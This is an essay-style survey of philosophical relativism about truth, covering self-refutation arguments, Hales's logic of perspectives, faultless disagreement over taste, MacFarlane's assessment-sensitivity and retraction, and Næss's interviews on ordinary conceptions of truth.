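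A relativist who lets the series continue is less clearly in trouble. Absolutists have an endless series too, because if it is true that snow is white, it is true that it is true that snow is white, and so on. That series is harmless, since we can understand the first claim without the later ones. The relativist's series is worse if "for Protagoras" is part of what Protagoras says, because every statement would need a further qualification before it had a definite meaning. If "the wind is cold" is complete as it stands, and only people's judgments of it vary, then Protagoras can simply assert his doctrine and leave others to judge it. But he can't report, from no particular perspective, what is true for whom.

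### Contradicting oneself and defeating one's own purpose

Claims can refute themselves to different degrees. In a chapter of *A Companion to Relativism* (2011), edited by the philosopher Steven Hales, Max Kölbel gives the example of a person who shouts "I am not shouting". The shouting shows that the claim is false, but the same person could have said it truly in a quiet voice. Nobody can truly say "I am not saying anything", although it is true of anyone who keeps quiet. The claim that there are no truths cannot be true at all, because if there were no truths, it would be true that there are none, and that would itself be a truth.

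J. L. Mackie analysed these differences in 1964, and called the worst kind absolute self-refutation. It arises with phrases, such as "it is possible that", that we can put in front of any true statement to get another true statement. If it were true that nothing is possible, then that would itself be possible, so something would be possible. Mackie thought that "it is absolutely true that" works in the same way. If so, "there are no absolute truths" implies that it is absolutely true that there are none, and contradicts itself.

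The relativist will reject Mackie's assumption that whatever is true is absolutely true. As Mitchell says, the argument begs the question, because that assumption is the point in dispute. Siegel would reply that the assumption is fair if nobody can explain relative truth without relying on absolute truth. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether relativists can give such an explanation of "true for".

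Relativists could instead exempt their own thesis. The nineteenth-century French philosopher Auguste Comte declared that all is relative, and added that this was the only absolute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a position coherent but implausible, because it is hard to see what would justify the exception. Taken literally, Comte's slogan may not even be coherent. If "all else is relative" is true from every perspective, then so is "all else is relative or snow is green", provided that every perspective respects elementary logic. This is a second absolute truth, so the slogan is false. To avoid this problem, Comte would also have to exempt everything that follows from the slogan.

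Lockie (2003) argues in *Relativism and Reflexivity* that strong relativists must either treat their thesis as the one absolute truth or say that it is true for relativists. Most choose the second option. They then face a different charge, which Mackie called operational self-refutation and Kölbel calls conversational self-refutation. According to this charge, their thesis may be consistent, but anyone who asserts it or argues for it undermines their own assertion or argument.

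Kölbel (1999), in *Saving Relativism from Its Saviour*, states the charge of self-refutation in terms of the purpose of assertion. We assert things to pass on information, and an assertion succeeds when it is true and our audience comes to believe it. If truth is relative and no perspective is the correct one, the audience has no way to know what to believe. On this view, anyone who seriously asserts relativism presupposes that it is false. Gareth Evans raised a related worry about what speakers could be aiming at. Hilary Putnam and Jürgen Habermas similarly argued that rational discussion presupposes a truth that is not relative.

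The relativist answers that instead of absolute truth, an audience needs only a reason to think that the speaker's perspective resembles its own in the respects that bear on the claim. Someone who recommends a restaurant to a friend with similar tastes gives the friend useful information, even if the food is good only relative to those tastes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that everyday talk may also presuppose that space and time are not relative, and physicists do not treat this as an objection to the relativity of space and time.

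In his introduction to the *Companion*, Hales describes a dilemma that critics pose for relativists who argue for their view. If relativists present their arguments from a neutral perspective, they admit that there is one. If they argue from their own perspective, people with other perspectives have no reason to accept those arguments.

The weak point of the conversational charge is its claim about people with other perspectives. Whatever we think about truth, we persuade people from premises they already accept, and two perspectives can differ over relativism while agreeing about logic and much else. A relativist can use that common ground to argue that absolutists are committed to relativism by their own standards. There may not be enough common ground, since the two sides disagree about what truth is, and an absolutist who finds none can reasonably ignore the relativist. So the charge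 shows that relativists cannot expect to convince everybody, but not that they are wrong or have nothing to say to anyone.

### Hales's logic of perspectives

Hales tried to settle the matter formally in "A Consistent Relativism", a 1997 paper in the journal *Mind*. He modelled relativism on modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. Modal logicians treat a proposition as possible if it is true in some possible world, and as necessary if it is true in all of them. Hales put perspectives in place of worlds and used two operators, which we can write as follows:

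- ◇p means that p is true in some perspective, or relatively true.
- □p means that p is true in all perspectives, or absolutely true.

If a proposition is relatively true when it is true in some perspectives, and absolutely true when it is true in all of them, then every absolutely true proposition is also relatively true. Kölbel calls a proposition "merely relative" if it is true in some perspectives and untrue in others.

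"Everything is relative" then becomes the thesis, call it R, that every proposition is true in some perspective and untrue in another. Absolutism is the denial of R, so it says that at least one proposition has the same truth value in all perspectives. Hales argues that R is inconsistent. A short version of the argument comes from his 2006 book, as summarised in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Relativism and the Foundations of Philosophy*:

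1. Suppose that R is true in all perspectives. Then R is itself a proposition that doesn't vary, so R is false.
2. Suppose instead that R is true in only some perspectives. Then there is a perspective in which R is untrue and absolutism is true.
3. In that perspective, it is true that some proposition, call it q, is true in all perspectives.
4. Whatever is absolutely true according to one perspective is absolutely true. In symbols, if ◇□q, then □q.
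5. So q is true in all perspectives, and R is false again.

The second half of the argument depends on the principle in step 4, which Hales calls P. P corresponds to the principle in S5, a standard system of modal logic, that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. This is plausible for logical possibility, where the same worlds are possible relative to every world. For other kinds of possibility, logicians let the range of possible worlds differ from world to world.

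Hales's system has the same flexibility. He introduces a relation between perspectives called commensurability, and counts a proposition as absolutely true from a given perspective if it is true in all the perspectives commensurable with that one. Suppose Anna takes account of her own perspective and Ben's, while Ben takes account only of his own. Ben believes that the soul is immortal, and Anna does not. From Ben's perspective, "the soul is immortal" is absolutely true, because it is true in the only perspective he takes account of. From Anna's perspective, it is true in Ben's perspective that this is an absolute truth, but it is not one, because the proposition is untrue in hers, so P fails. P is certain to hold if commensurability is symmetric (if Anna takes account of Ben, Ben takes account of Anna) and transitive (if Anna takes account of Ben and Ben takes account of Carl, Anna takes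 account of Carl), because then perspectives that are commensurable with each other are commensurable with all the same perspectives.

Tomoji Shogenji criticised Hales's 1997 argument against global relativism in the same year, and Kölbel later explained its error in detail. Hales reasoned that if R is true in some perspective, then the truth value of every proposition varies. But it follows only that, *according to that perspective*, the truth value of every proposition varies. Hales omits this qualification, just as Plato's fourth step omits "for them".

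The argument therefore needs P to be valid, and Kölbel sees no reason why a relativist should grant P. Hales wrote that "there is no deep fact about commensurability" and that he had invented the relation to suit the logic, so relativists can invent a different one. Hales had also hoped that both sides could accept his system and argue within it on equal terms, but a system that includes P makes R false by logic alone. Global relativists have an obvious reason to reject P, because they would expect perspectives to differ about what is absolute, as they do about everything else.

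Rejecting P does not fully rescue R. R covers every proposition, including "the wind is cold or it is not", so it requires perspectives in which a tautology is untrue. Kölbel asks who would be interested in such perspectives, and in his later chapter he argues that relativists have to exempt such claims. He also concludes that a global relativism that avoids more basic difficulties like this one has little to fear from self-refutation.

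Ressler (2012), in *Thoroughly Relativistic Perspectives*, built five formal systems and found that each allows at least one perspective that is relativistic throughout. When he added an operator for expressing a statement's value in a given perspective, only one system still allowed such a perspective. That system uses a nonnormal modal logic, which gives up some of the usual rules for reasoning about necessity. Global relativism can therefore be consistent, but relativists who want to state it fully may have to change their logic.

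Hales more cautiously replaced R with the thesis that whatever is true is relatively true (if p, then ◇p). The argument doesn't refute this thesis, because the thesis doesn't require any truth to vary between perspectives. It can even be true in all perspectives, since it is then true in some, which is enough to make it relatively true.

The same feature makes it a poor statement of relativism. Kölbel points out that even the strictest absolutist could agree that every truth is true in at least one perspective. Hales admitted this and suggested that relativists should also argue that most truths are merely relative. For Kölbel, relativists must also deny that any one perspective is the correct one, and this denial makes the question about assertion pressing.

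### Relativism about only some things

Local relativism avoids self-refutation as long as its thesis lies outside the area it covers, as relativism about taste does. Relativism about philosophical claims is also local, but it is itself a philosophical claim, so it has to apply to itself. "Nobody ought to judge another culture's morals" is a moral judgment, and if all moral judgments are relative to a culture, it binds only the cultures that accept it. Boghossian's objection to relativism about justification is similar, because it concerns the status of the relativist's own principles of evidence. Relativists about empirical matters can also get into difficulty through their evidence. Someone who argues from Evans-Pritchard's reports of the Azande that all empirical truth is relative relies on an empirical claim about what the Azande believe, and by the relativist's own account that claim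 is true only from some perspectives.

A local relativism that does not apply to itself is consistent, but its defenders still have to show that it is true. They also have to answer Boghossian's objection about slavery, that relativism leaves the two sides with nothing to disagree about.

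## Can one claim be true for one judge and false for another?

Suppose A and B share a bag of pretzels. A says that pretzels are tasty, and B says that they are not. Both have eaten plenty of pretzels, and neither has a cold. They seem to disagree, because B denies exactly what A affirms, yet neither seems to be mistaken. Relativists about taste think both impressions are correct, and many of them regard such disputes as the main reason to believe in relative truth.

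In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel calls a disagreement faultless if one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. He thinks some disputes about taste are faultless, but not all. Someone who has forgotten what a film star looked like may be wrong about which of two stars was prettier, and a photograph can show the error. But he thinks some disputes stay faultless even after everyone has looked at the photographs.

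### A proof that somebody is mistaken

Two plausible principles seem to make faultless disagreement impossible. One is the equivalence schema, that it is true that *p* if and only if *p*. The other, which we can call the mistake principle, is that it is a mistake to believe a proposition that is not true. Kölbel combines them as follows:

1. A believes that pretzels are tasty.
2. B believes that pretzels are not tasty.
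3. Suppose that pretzels are tasty.
4. Then it is not true that pretzels are not tasty. (From 3 and the equivalence schema.)
5. So B has made a mistake. (From 2, 4 and the mistake principle.)
6. Suppose instead that pretzels are not tasty.
7. Then it is not true that pretzels are tasty. (From 6 and the equivalence schema.)
8. So A has made a mistake. (From 1, 7 and the mistake principle.)
9. So either A or B has made a mistake.

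The same steps work for any two people and any proposition, so it appears that no disagreement is faultless.

Absolutists accept this conclusion. They can say that either A or B is wrong, even if nobody will ever find out which. Kölbel objects that this doesn't explain why we treat the dispute so differently from others. When two people disagree about how many people are in a room, they assume that one of them has miscounted and count again, whereas A and B don't assume that either of them has made a mistake.

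In 1992 Crispin Wright defended a more moderate position, on which A and B may both have done everything they should, even though one of them has a false belief. Kölbel finds it hard to see how A's belief could be false if A has tasted the pretzels carefully, knows everything relevant and understands the word "tasty". If it could, A should have been more cautious and formed no opinion.

Wright later turned to intuitionistic logic, in which we may not assume without proof that pretzels either are tasty or are not. Step 9 needs that assumption, so an intuitionist can refuse to say that one of the two has made a mistake. But a variant of the proof still shows that they can't both be free of mistakes, so the intuitionist can't call the dispute faultless.

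Expressivists think that "pretzels are tasty" expresses an attitude and is not, strictly speaking, true or false, but this does not help either. We can restate the mistake principle without the word "true": if pretzels are not tasty, it is a mistake to believe that they are. If expressivists allow that A and B contradict each other, the proof then works as before.

Kölbel rejects the mistake principle. The philosopher Huw Price argued that without something like it, people who contradicted each other would have no reason to think that one of them was wrong, and so no reason to argue, and arguing is how people pool what they know. Kölbel agrees that argument is valuable, but thinks that a sensible language would treat contradiction as a sign of error only on some subjects. If one person correctly believes that there are 25 chairs in a room, nobody can correctly believe that there are not.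 But adults who dislike chocolate ice cream still let a child believe that it is delicious. They would correct a child who called it delicious but never wanted any, because that child would not have understood the word. Believing that a food is tasty goes with wanting to eat it, and people want different things, so it would make no sense to require everyone to agree.

Kölbel replaces the principle with a relative one, on which people are mistaken when they believe something untrue in their own perspective. He cannot just exempt taste from the original principle, because A can be wrong about pretzels even by A's own standards. A perspective assigns truth values to propositions, and which perspective people have depends partly on their reactions. Someone disgusted by anchovies, for example, cannot have a perspective in which anchovies are tasty. The proof then fails at step 5, because even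 if pretzels are tasty in A's perspective, it does not follow that B believes something untrue in B's.

The new principle covers every proposition, including those about chairs, but the number of chairs is still not a matter of opinion. On objective subjects, the rules for forming beliefs do not allow two people's perspectives to differ, so when two people disagree about how many chairs there are, one of them is mistaken.

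### Three accounts of the dispute

Contextualists reject the proof because they deny that A and B disagree in the sense it requires. On their view, A says that pretzels are tasty by A's standards, B says that they are not tasty by B's standards, and both claims are true. The table compares this view with absolutism and relativism.

| | What A and B say | Whose tastes decide whether A's claim is true | Do they contradict each other? | Has anyone made a mistake? |
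|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutism | A affirms one proposition and B denies it | Nobody's in particular | Yes | Yes, either A or B |
| Contextualism | Two propositions, one about A's standards and one about B's | A's | No | No |
| Relativism | A affirms one proposition and B denies it | Those of whoever is assessing the claim | Yes | Not by their own standards, but each is wrong by the other's |

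Kölbel argues against contextualism with the example of a person, A, who changes their mind about pretzels. On Monday, A believes that pretzels are tasty and also believes "I like pretzels". After trying several more brands on Tuesday, A thinks on Wednesday that Monday's belief about pretzels was false, because pretzels are not tasty, but that Monday's belief about A's own preferences was true. If "pretzels are tasty" only means that A likes them, the two beliefs were the same, and A is wrong to treat them differently. Contextualists can instead let "tasty" refer to the standards of a group or its experts, but A could also change their mind about pretzels while still believing that the group liked them.

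Sasha's reaction to Joe's Vegemite sandwich suggested that "tasty" does not mean "tasty to me", and MacFarlane, in *Replies to Raffman, Stanley, and Wright*, supports this by comparing how people can reply to each phrase. Someone who disputes that pretzels are tasty can still answer "That's true" or "I didn't realise that" to "Pretzels are tasty to me", but giving either answer to "Pretzels are tasty" would mean giving up the dispute. Contextualists need to explain this difference.

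Diana Raffman suggests a contextualist explanation on which B's "No" may mean that A ought to have different tastes, not that what A said is false. MacFarlane replies with the case of Sam, who has run away from home, is hiding in the woods, and says "It is dark here". Someone who thinks that Sam ought to be in a well-lit living room can't express this by saying "No, it is light here". If "tasty" refers to the speaker's tastes in the way that "here" refers to the speaker's location, it is unclear why "No" can be used to say what someone's tastes ought to be but not where someone ought to be.

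### Truth at a world, at a time and for a judge

The idea that truth is relative to something is not radical. For decades, philosophers of language have used theories in which a proposition is true or false only relative to a possible world, a complete way things might have been. The proposition that dodos are extinct is true in the actual world but false in a possible world where sailors never reached Mauritius and the birds survived. Many theorists also make truth relative to a time, since "Dodos are extinct" was false in 1500. David Lewis added a place as well, so that "It is raining" expresses something that is true in one city and false in another.

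David Kaplan, who did much to develop this framework, called such a combination of world, time and perhaps other features a circumstance of evaluation. On his account, the situation in which someone speaks helps to determine which proposition they express, as when "I'm happy" is about whoever says it. The situation also supplies the circumstance in which to evaluate that proposition, normally the world and time of speaking. It can do the second without the first. For example, "Dodos are extinct" is not about the speaker, but whether someone speaks truly in saying it still depends on the world they are in.

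Lasersohn's *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste* extends the framework to taste by adding an individual, usually called the judge, to the world and the time. The proposition that pretzels are tasty is then true at the actual world today with A as judge, and false at the same world and time with B as judge. B denies exactly what A asserts, yet both can speak truly.

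The facts of a conversation do not settle who the judge is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lasersohn thinks people usually take themselves as judge, which he calls the autocentric perspective. Sometimes they adopt an exocentric perspective and judge by someone else's tastes, as a parent may when asking a small child on a merry-go-round, "Is this fun?"

MacFarlane (2005), in *Making Sense of Relative Truth*, points out that whether a theory is relativist depends on how it chooses an aesthetic standard, not on whether it includes one. Suppose that every proposition about beauty is true or false only relative to a world and an aesthetic standard. An absolutist can accept this and add that the standard to use is always the One True Aesthetic Standard, whoever is speaking. Someone else might say it is always the speaker's standard. A relativist about truth says it is the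 standard of whoever is assessing the claim.

Nonindexical contextualism, the view that the speaker's standard decides whether a claim is true, is easy to confuse with relativism. Pérez-Navarro, in *No matter who*, counts Kölbel among its defenders. Like relativists, nonindexical contextualists hold that A and B dispute a single proposition. The two views differ on what C, who loves pretzels, should say after overhearing the conversation. According to nonindexical contextualists, C should say that A and B both spoke truly, since each remark fits its speaker's tastes. According to MacFarlane, C should say that only A did.

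MacFarlane distinguishes the context of use, in which someone makes a claim, from the context of assessment, in which someone judges it. A proposition is assessment-sensitive if its truth value varies with the context of assessment while the context of use stays fixed. On his account, A's remark "Pretzels are tasty" is true as used in one context and assessed from another if and only if pretzels, in the world of the first context, are tasty by the standards of the assessor in the second. Relativism about truth is the view that at least one sentence is assessment-sensitive.

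Isidora Stojanovic has argued that relativism and contextualism are notational variants, because we can translate each into the other. Whatever a relativist puts into the circumstance of evaluation, a contextualist can put into the sentence as an unspoken "for so-and-so", and the two will agree about when the result is true. Pérez-Navarro replies that the translation leaves out whether the truth value of A's remark can change after A makes it. For contextualists of either kind, the context of use fixes that truth value permanently, whereas for relativists it can keep changing as new people assess the remark or as A's tastes change.

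### The duty to take it back

A formal definition of "true as assessed from" specifies which claims the phrase applies to, but doesn't explain what it means for a claim to be true in this sense. Michael Dummett made a similar point about chess. Someone who learned which final positions count as winning, but not that players try to win, would not understand what winning is. Dummett thought that understanding truth likewise requires knowing that people who make assertions aim at it.

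MacFarlane looks for a similar account of relative truth, but the aim of assertion does not provide one. If speakers should assert what is true as assessed from *some* context, they may assert almost anything. If they should assert only what is true as assessed from *every* context, they may never call anything tasty. Requiring truth as assessed from *most* contexts seems arbitrary, and is hard to apply if there are infinitely many. Requiring truth as assessed from the speaker's own context is sensible, but a nonindexical contextualist would give the same advice, so it does not explain what is distinctive about relativism.

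MacFarlane therefore turns from the conditions for making an assertion to its consequences. Asserting something commits a person to withdrawing it if it turns out to be untrue. We could not take seriously anyone who admitted that a statement was untrue but stood by it anyway. If truth is relative, we need to know relative to which context a statement must be untrue before the speaker has to withdraw it. It cannot be the challenger's context. If a speaker withdrew some assertions because Bob's tastes made them untrue, and others because Marie's did, the remaining ones would reflect nobody's point of view.

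MacFarlane answers that the relevant context is the one the asserter occupies when considering the challenge. People who assert something commit themselves to withdrawing it in any later context where it is shown to be untrue *as assessed from that context*. He compares this to a commitment to refill a pitcher whenever it is empty, which is open-ended but not mysterious. An asserter may also take on duties to give reasons when challenged and to accept some responsibility if others rely on the assertion, and MacFarlane makes these duties relative in the same way.

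MacFarlane stated the view as two rules in a 2014 book, and Wright sets them out in *Assessment-Sensitivity* (2016). Under the Reflexive Truth Rule, people may assert something only if it is true as used in, and assessed from, their present context. Under the Retraction Rule, they must retract any earlier assertion they have not already retracted if it is not true as used in the earlier context and assessed from the present one.

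Suppose A loves pretzels at 30 and says that they are tasty, but can't stand them at 60. Contextualists of both kinds hold that A spoke truly at 30 and has nothing to retract. MacFarlane holds that A was entitled to say so at 30 but must retract it at 60. Under his relativism, someone else's dislike of pretzels, such as B's, never obliges A to retract.

If this is right, the phrase "true as assessed from" makes sense, and there could be a language in which "tasty" works as relativists describe. That would establish the weakest form of relativism about truth, which says that some conceivable language contains an assessment-sensitive sentence. To find out whether English is such a language, we still have to look at how people use "tasty".

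### Tomorrow's sea battle

MacFarlane has also applied the idea to claims about the future, which do not depend on taste. Aristotle's example was a sea battle. On Monday, A says there will be a sea battle on Tuesday, and B says there will not. Suppose the laws of nature and everything that has happened so far leave both outcomes possible, so that nothing about the world on Monday determines which of them is right.

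The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two conflicting intuitions. On Monday, A's claim seems not yet true or false. But if the ships are firing at each other on Tuesday, A seems to have been right on Monday. MacFarlane proposes to keep both intuitions. On his view, the same claim, made on the same occasion, is neither true nor false as assessed on Monday but true as assessed on Tuesday, so B has to retract on Tuesday and A does not.

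This relativity is milder than the kind MacFarlane finds in taste, because the truth value depends on when someone assesses the claim, not on what that person is like. A and B have the same tastes and standards, and everyone who assesses the two claims on Tuesday should reach the same verdict.

The proposal implies that A should not have said "there will be a battle" on Monday. The Reflexive Truth Rule permits A to assert only what is true as assessed at the time, and the claim was not true as assessed then. The same would go for every claim about an undetermined future, which the philosopher Mark Schroeder thinks is crazy. In *Replies to Egan, Schroeder, and Harman*, MacFarlane (2016) answers that people seldom mean such claims without qualification. Someone who says "I'll arrive on the 9:30 train" normally means barring something like a strike or an earthquake, and will say so if challenged.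 MacFarlane also offers a version of the theory that leaves open whether people may assert such claims.

Moruzzi and Wright (2009) raise a deeper problem in *Trumping Assessments and the Aristotelian Future*. They argue that someone who uses relativism to defend the open future can never justifiably give an example of relative truth. The example would have to be of the form "What A said on Monday is true as assessed on Tuesday but not true as assessed on Monday". Nobody can assert this on Monday, because the first half depends on whether there will be a battle on Tuesday, which is still open. On Tuesday, with the battle under way, people look back and judge that A's remark was already true on Monday, so they reject the second half.

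Moruzzi and Wright do not think taste raises this difficulty, because what is tasty by B's standards is not itself a matter of taste. A can therefore admit that "pretzels are tasty" is true by A's standards and false by B's. Moruzzi and Wright also say that their argument concerns one set of views about the future and may not apply to MacFarlane's own. A relativist about the future can still state the general rule that links Monday's assessments to Tuesday's, because the rule does not imply that there will or will not be a battle. But nobody is ever in a position to give an instance of it, which remains awkward.

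### "Might", "knows" and moral claims

Relativists have extended the approach to several other words, including "might". Suppose Sandra says "Susan might be at the store". An eavesdropper who knows that Susan is on vacation judges that Sandra is wrong, although nothing Sandra knows rules out Susan being there. According to relativists, Sandra's claim is true relative to what she knows and false relative to what the eavesdropper knows. Stephenson's *A Parallel Account of Epistemic Modals and Predicates of Personal Taste* develops this idea by taking over Lasersohn's judge and using the judge's knowledge in place of the judge's tastes.

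"Knows" may work similarly. A says "I know my car is in the driveway". B, who has just come from a seminar on scepticism, says that A does not know this, because a thief could have taken the car a minute ago. A contextualist would say they use "know" with different standards of evidence in mind. MacFarlane holds that they disagree about a single proposition, which is true as assessed by everyday standards and false as assessed by the seminar's.

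MacFarlane does not argue for moral relativism. People call pretzels tasty even though they know well that others disagree, so it is hard to believe that they think they are reporting an objective fact. He finds it much easier to defend the view that words such as "virtuous" or "morally right" describe something objective. He thinks only that people who want to be moral relativists would do better to adopt his version than older ones. Ralph Wedgwood similarly doubts that arguments from faultless disagreement carry over to morality. He thinks that if the fundamental moral principles can be known by reflection alone, at least one party to a basic moral disagreement is inexcusably irrational, and nobody would say this about A or B.

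Moral relativists also face an objection about progress, which Annalisa Coliva and Sebastiano Moruzzi have pressed against the semantic version of the view. Most of us think that societies made moral progress when they abolished slavery. But if "slavery is permissible" means only that slavery is permissible by the speaker's standards, a slaveholder who said it spoke truly, and abolition merely replaced one set of standards with another. MacFarlane's type of relativism does better, because it lets people today assess the slaveholder's claim by present standards, which make the claim false and abolition an improvement. By the slaveholder's standards, however, abolition was a decline, and a relativist has to regard neither assessment as privileged. This still seems to fall short of what people usually mean by moral progress, which is more than a move towards their own standards.

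### What should a speaker aim at?

Gareth Evans raised the best-known objection to assessment-sensitivity before MacFarlane developed his theory. Evans was objecting to the idea that the same utterance might be correct when assessed at one time and incorrect when assessed at another. Knowing that a statement is correct now but will be incorrect later would not help a speaker decide whether to make it. Evans asked of such a speaker, "What should he aim at, or take others to be aiming at?" Any answer would let us say, once and for all, whether the speaker had hit the target, so we could use "correct" to mean that and drop the relative notion.

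The Reflexive Truth Rule is an answer of this kind. Under it, A should aim at what is true as assessed from A's own context at the time. A liked pretzels at 30, so A followed the rule in calling them tasty then, and nothing later changes that. The relativist has to deny that this also settles whether what A said is true. The Retraction Rule gives a reason to separate the two questions, because at 60 A has to withdraw a claim that was proper to make at 30.

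The charge of conversational self-refutation, that a relativist's listeners cannot know what to believe, has a counterpart here. If A convinces B that pretzels are tasty, B acquires a belief that is false by B's standards. Andy Egan, who is sympathetic to relativism, would treat an assertion as an invitation to its audience. Someone who says "Vegemite is tasty" invites listeners to think of themselves as disposed to enjoy Vegemite, and listeners who do not want to think of themselves that way will reject the remark. MacFarlane replies that we make assertions to pass on information, but also to joke, take a stand, bully people, or show a teacher what we know. He also doubts that incompatible invitations amount to the kind of disagreement we find between A and B. If one person proposes going to the movies and another proposes the ballet, their proposals conflict, but neither makes the other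 inaccurate.

In *Relative Correctness*, Marques argues that Evans's objection still applies after MacFarlane moves the relativity from assertion to retraction. Her example is Smith, who loves crème brûlée and knows that everyone in her family stops enjoying sweets at 60. If MacFarlane is right, Smith should be puzzled whenever she praises crème brûlée, because she takes on a duty to withdraw the remark when her tastes change, even though that future change gives her no reason to doubt it now. Marques thinks Smith will praise it without hesitation and without accepting any such duty. Smith is sincere, serious and rational, so if she does not accept the duty, assertion does not involve it.

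Marques also thinks that MacFarlane's own reasoning counts against the duty. He does not allow B to force A to retract, and the natural explanation is that B's tastes are no more accurate than A's. But Smith's tastes at 60 are no more accurate than her tastes at 30. If other people with different tastes have no authority over her assertions, it is unclear why her older self should. Marques compares the British government's refusal in 2012 to pardon the mathematician Alan Turing posthumously for his conviction for indecency. The justice minister called the law cruel and absurd, but said that Turing had been properly convicted under it. Similarly, Marques suggests, people who change their standards may criticise the old standards and leave the old verdicts alone. (Turing did receive a royal pardon the following year.)

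Part of Marques's objection loses its force if retracting an assertion does not mean admitting a mistake. In his reply to Raffman, MacFarlane says that it does not. On his account, to retract an assertion is to take it back, as one might revoke a promise or cancel an order, so Smith at 60 need not think she did anything wrong at 30. But this does not explain why she should retract her earlier assertion. A relativist could answer that if Smith says at 60 that crème brûlée is not tasty while her earlier assertion still stands, she is committed to both a proposition and its negation. B's opinions create no such conflict because they are not hers. But this answer assumes that Smith affirmed at 30 the same proposition she denies at 60, and that an assertion about taste stays in force for thirty years unless the speaker cancels it. Contextualists deny the first assumption, and the second may well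 surprise Smith.

Marques exempts claims about the future from her argument. When A says on Monday that there will be a battle on Tuesday, A already expects everyone to find out on Tuesday, so it is not strange for A to accept in advance the verdict reached then.

### What use would show that a claim is assessment-sensitive?

Wright asks what ordinary speakers could do to show that their word "tasty" is assessment-sensitive. The clearest sign would be that they treat two opposite verdicts as both correct. But this is hard to express on MacFarlane's theory. Suppose that C, the bystander, wants to say that neither A nor B is making any kind of mistake. C has to assess both claims by C's own tastes, and no one set of tastes makes both of them true. A nonindexical contextualist, by contrast, can easily say that both A and B spoke truly. Wright thinks this view is closer to what most people mean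 when they talk about "your truth" and "my truth".

MacFarlane relies on retraction as evidence for relativism, but Wright doubts that it is enough, since people retract all sorts of claims when they learn more. In Wright's example, someone walking in the mist on the Cuillin ridge on Skye sees a peak and says "That could be the summit". Later, the walker learns from a map that the summit is not visible from there and says "I was wrong. That peak couldn't have been the summit". The retraction seems to support relativism about "could", because the first remark was reasonable when the walker made it, but a contextualist can explain it too. The map shows that the glimpse through the mist was never good evidence about the summit, which is an ordinary reason for taking something back.

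Absolutists can also explain why people change their minds about food. If A withdraws the claim that pretzels are tasty, A may think that the earlier opinion was mistaken. The withdrawal would support relativism only if the way A made it showed that A considers the earlier opinion faultless at the time, and not merely justified by misleading evidence. Wright does not see how speakers who have only the everyday word "true" could show this.

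MacFarlane answers that if we took tastiness to be an objective property, we would hesitate to call a food tasty when we knew that equally good judges disagreed, or when we expected our own reactions to change. We don't hesitate, so an absolutist has to attribute to ordinary speakers "an implausible degree of unreflective chauvinism". The argument for relativism about taste combines this objection to absolutism with an objection to contextualism, which is that we are willing to take back claims about what is tasty when our tastes change.

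Wright thinks that a fourth position, which he calls minimalism, can explain both facts without any relative truth. According to minimalists, we understand "This pâté is delicious" when we know when people are entitled to say it and when they must withdraw it. Enjoying the pâté entitles people to say it, just as it entitles them to say "I like this pâté". But they may have to withdraw "This pâté is delicious" if they realise that they had just brushed their teeth, that nobody else likes it, or that the producer mistreats the geese. None of these discoveries would oblige them to withdraw "I like this pâté". Minimalists also hold that the word "true" adds nothing beyond the equivalence schema. Wright asks what a theory of relative truth would have left to explain.

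MacFarlane doubts that having unusual tastes obliges anyone to stop calling a food delicious, but he accepts the account in outline. He and the minimalists agree that "This is delicious" and "I like this" have the same conditions for assertion but different conditions for retraction, a combination that neither absolutists nor contextualists accept. He objects that a theory has to derive the rules for using "delicious" in indefinitely many longer sentences, such as "If the pâté is delicious, the guests will finish it", from the meanings of their parts. The standard way is to say how the parts contribute to the conditions under which the whole sentence is true. If minimalists produced a theory with the same structure but called its central notion something other than truth, he thinks the difference in name would matter little.

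Other critics think the name matters. Martin Montminy gives one reason in *Can we make sense of MacFarlane's relative truth?* We can explain "true in another possible world" with the ordinary word "true", since it means roughly that the proposition *would be* true if things were that way. Similarly, "true in 1500" means that it *was* true then. "True as assessed by B" has no obvious translation of this sort. If the best we can do is "seems true to B", relativists have changed the subject from truth to opinion. MacFarlane prefers to explain the phrase through its role in assertion and retraction, so his case again depends on whether people accept the duty to retract.

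Schroeder worries that the theory can describe too much. It lets us define a word whose application depends on how many garbage cans are near the person assessing a claim, and no human language contains such a word. MacFarlane replies that every semantic theory has this feature. Even without contexts of assessment, we can define a noun that applies only to his left sock, the moon and the number 7. He regards his framework as a tool for describing languages, not as an explanation of why languages have the words they do. The framework alone therefore gives us no reason to think that any particular word is assessment-sensitive, so relativists have to argue for each case separately.

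For taste, much of that argument depends on facts about retraction, which are hard to establish. MacFarlane explains that "Were you wrong to say that?" is a bad test because people can retract a claim without admitting fault. "Was what you said false?" is no better, because a nonindexical contextualist could say yes while thinking that the assertion was true when it was made. He prefers "Do you stand by your earlier assertion?", but concedes to Raffman that even someone who says no may not be retracting anything. People who say "Forget what I said before" may only mean that the remark is out of date. Researchers have nonetheless put questions like these to ordinary speakers, and Wyatt and Ulatowski's *Taste predicates and retraction data* proposes an improved framework for debating what the answers show.

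## What do people who are not philosophers mean by "true"?

Relativists, contextualists and absolutists all claim to describe how people ordinarily talk, but for a long time they relied on their own impressions. The Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss objected to this in the 1930s. He wondered how philosophers could claim to know what the man in the street means by truth when at best they seemed to have asked "their wives or assistants", so he decided to interview people.

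### Næss's interviews

Næss and his helpers interviewed about 300 people who were not professional philosophers. They asked for examples of truths, and asked what all true things have in common and whether truth is absolute. The interviewers knew little about theories of truth, so they were less likely to steer the conversation. In *Truth Conceived by Not Professional Philosophers* (1938), Næss reported that nearly everyone aged 13 or over arrived at formulations much like those of philosophers, though he admitted that this resemblance was a superficial test of whether they had understood the question.

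Ulatowski (2024), in *Intralinguistic Motivation for Pluralism about Truth*, counts at least thirteen kinds of answer among those Næss collected. Only 7% of participants described truth as agreement with reality, and 5% as agreement with fact. When Næss showed people each other's answers, they criticised or rejected 77% and accepted 14.5%. One person suggested that truth serves life, and another replied that lies serve life too. Næss concluded that it is nonsensical to speak of *the* common-sense view of truth.

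Ulatowski thinks the results support the view that there are several ways of being true. Asay, in *Arne Næss's Experiments in Truth*, thinks they support much less. He distinguishes the word "true", the concept people use when they think about truth, the property that true claims share, and people's theories about any of these, which are what Næss collected. Philosophers also have incompatible theories of truth, but we normally suppose that they disagree about the same thing. Some of Næss's subjects may have had no theory until an interviewer asked for one, since Næss said he had never heard a non-philosopher offer a definition of truth without being urged to.

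### True, certain and probable

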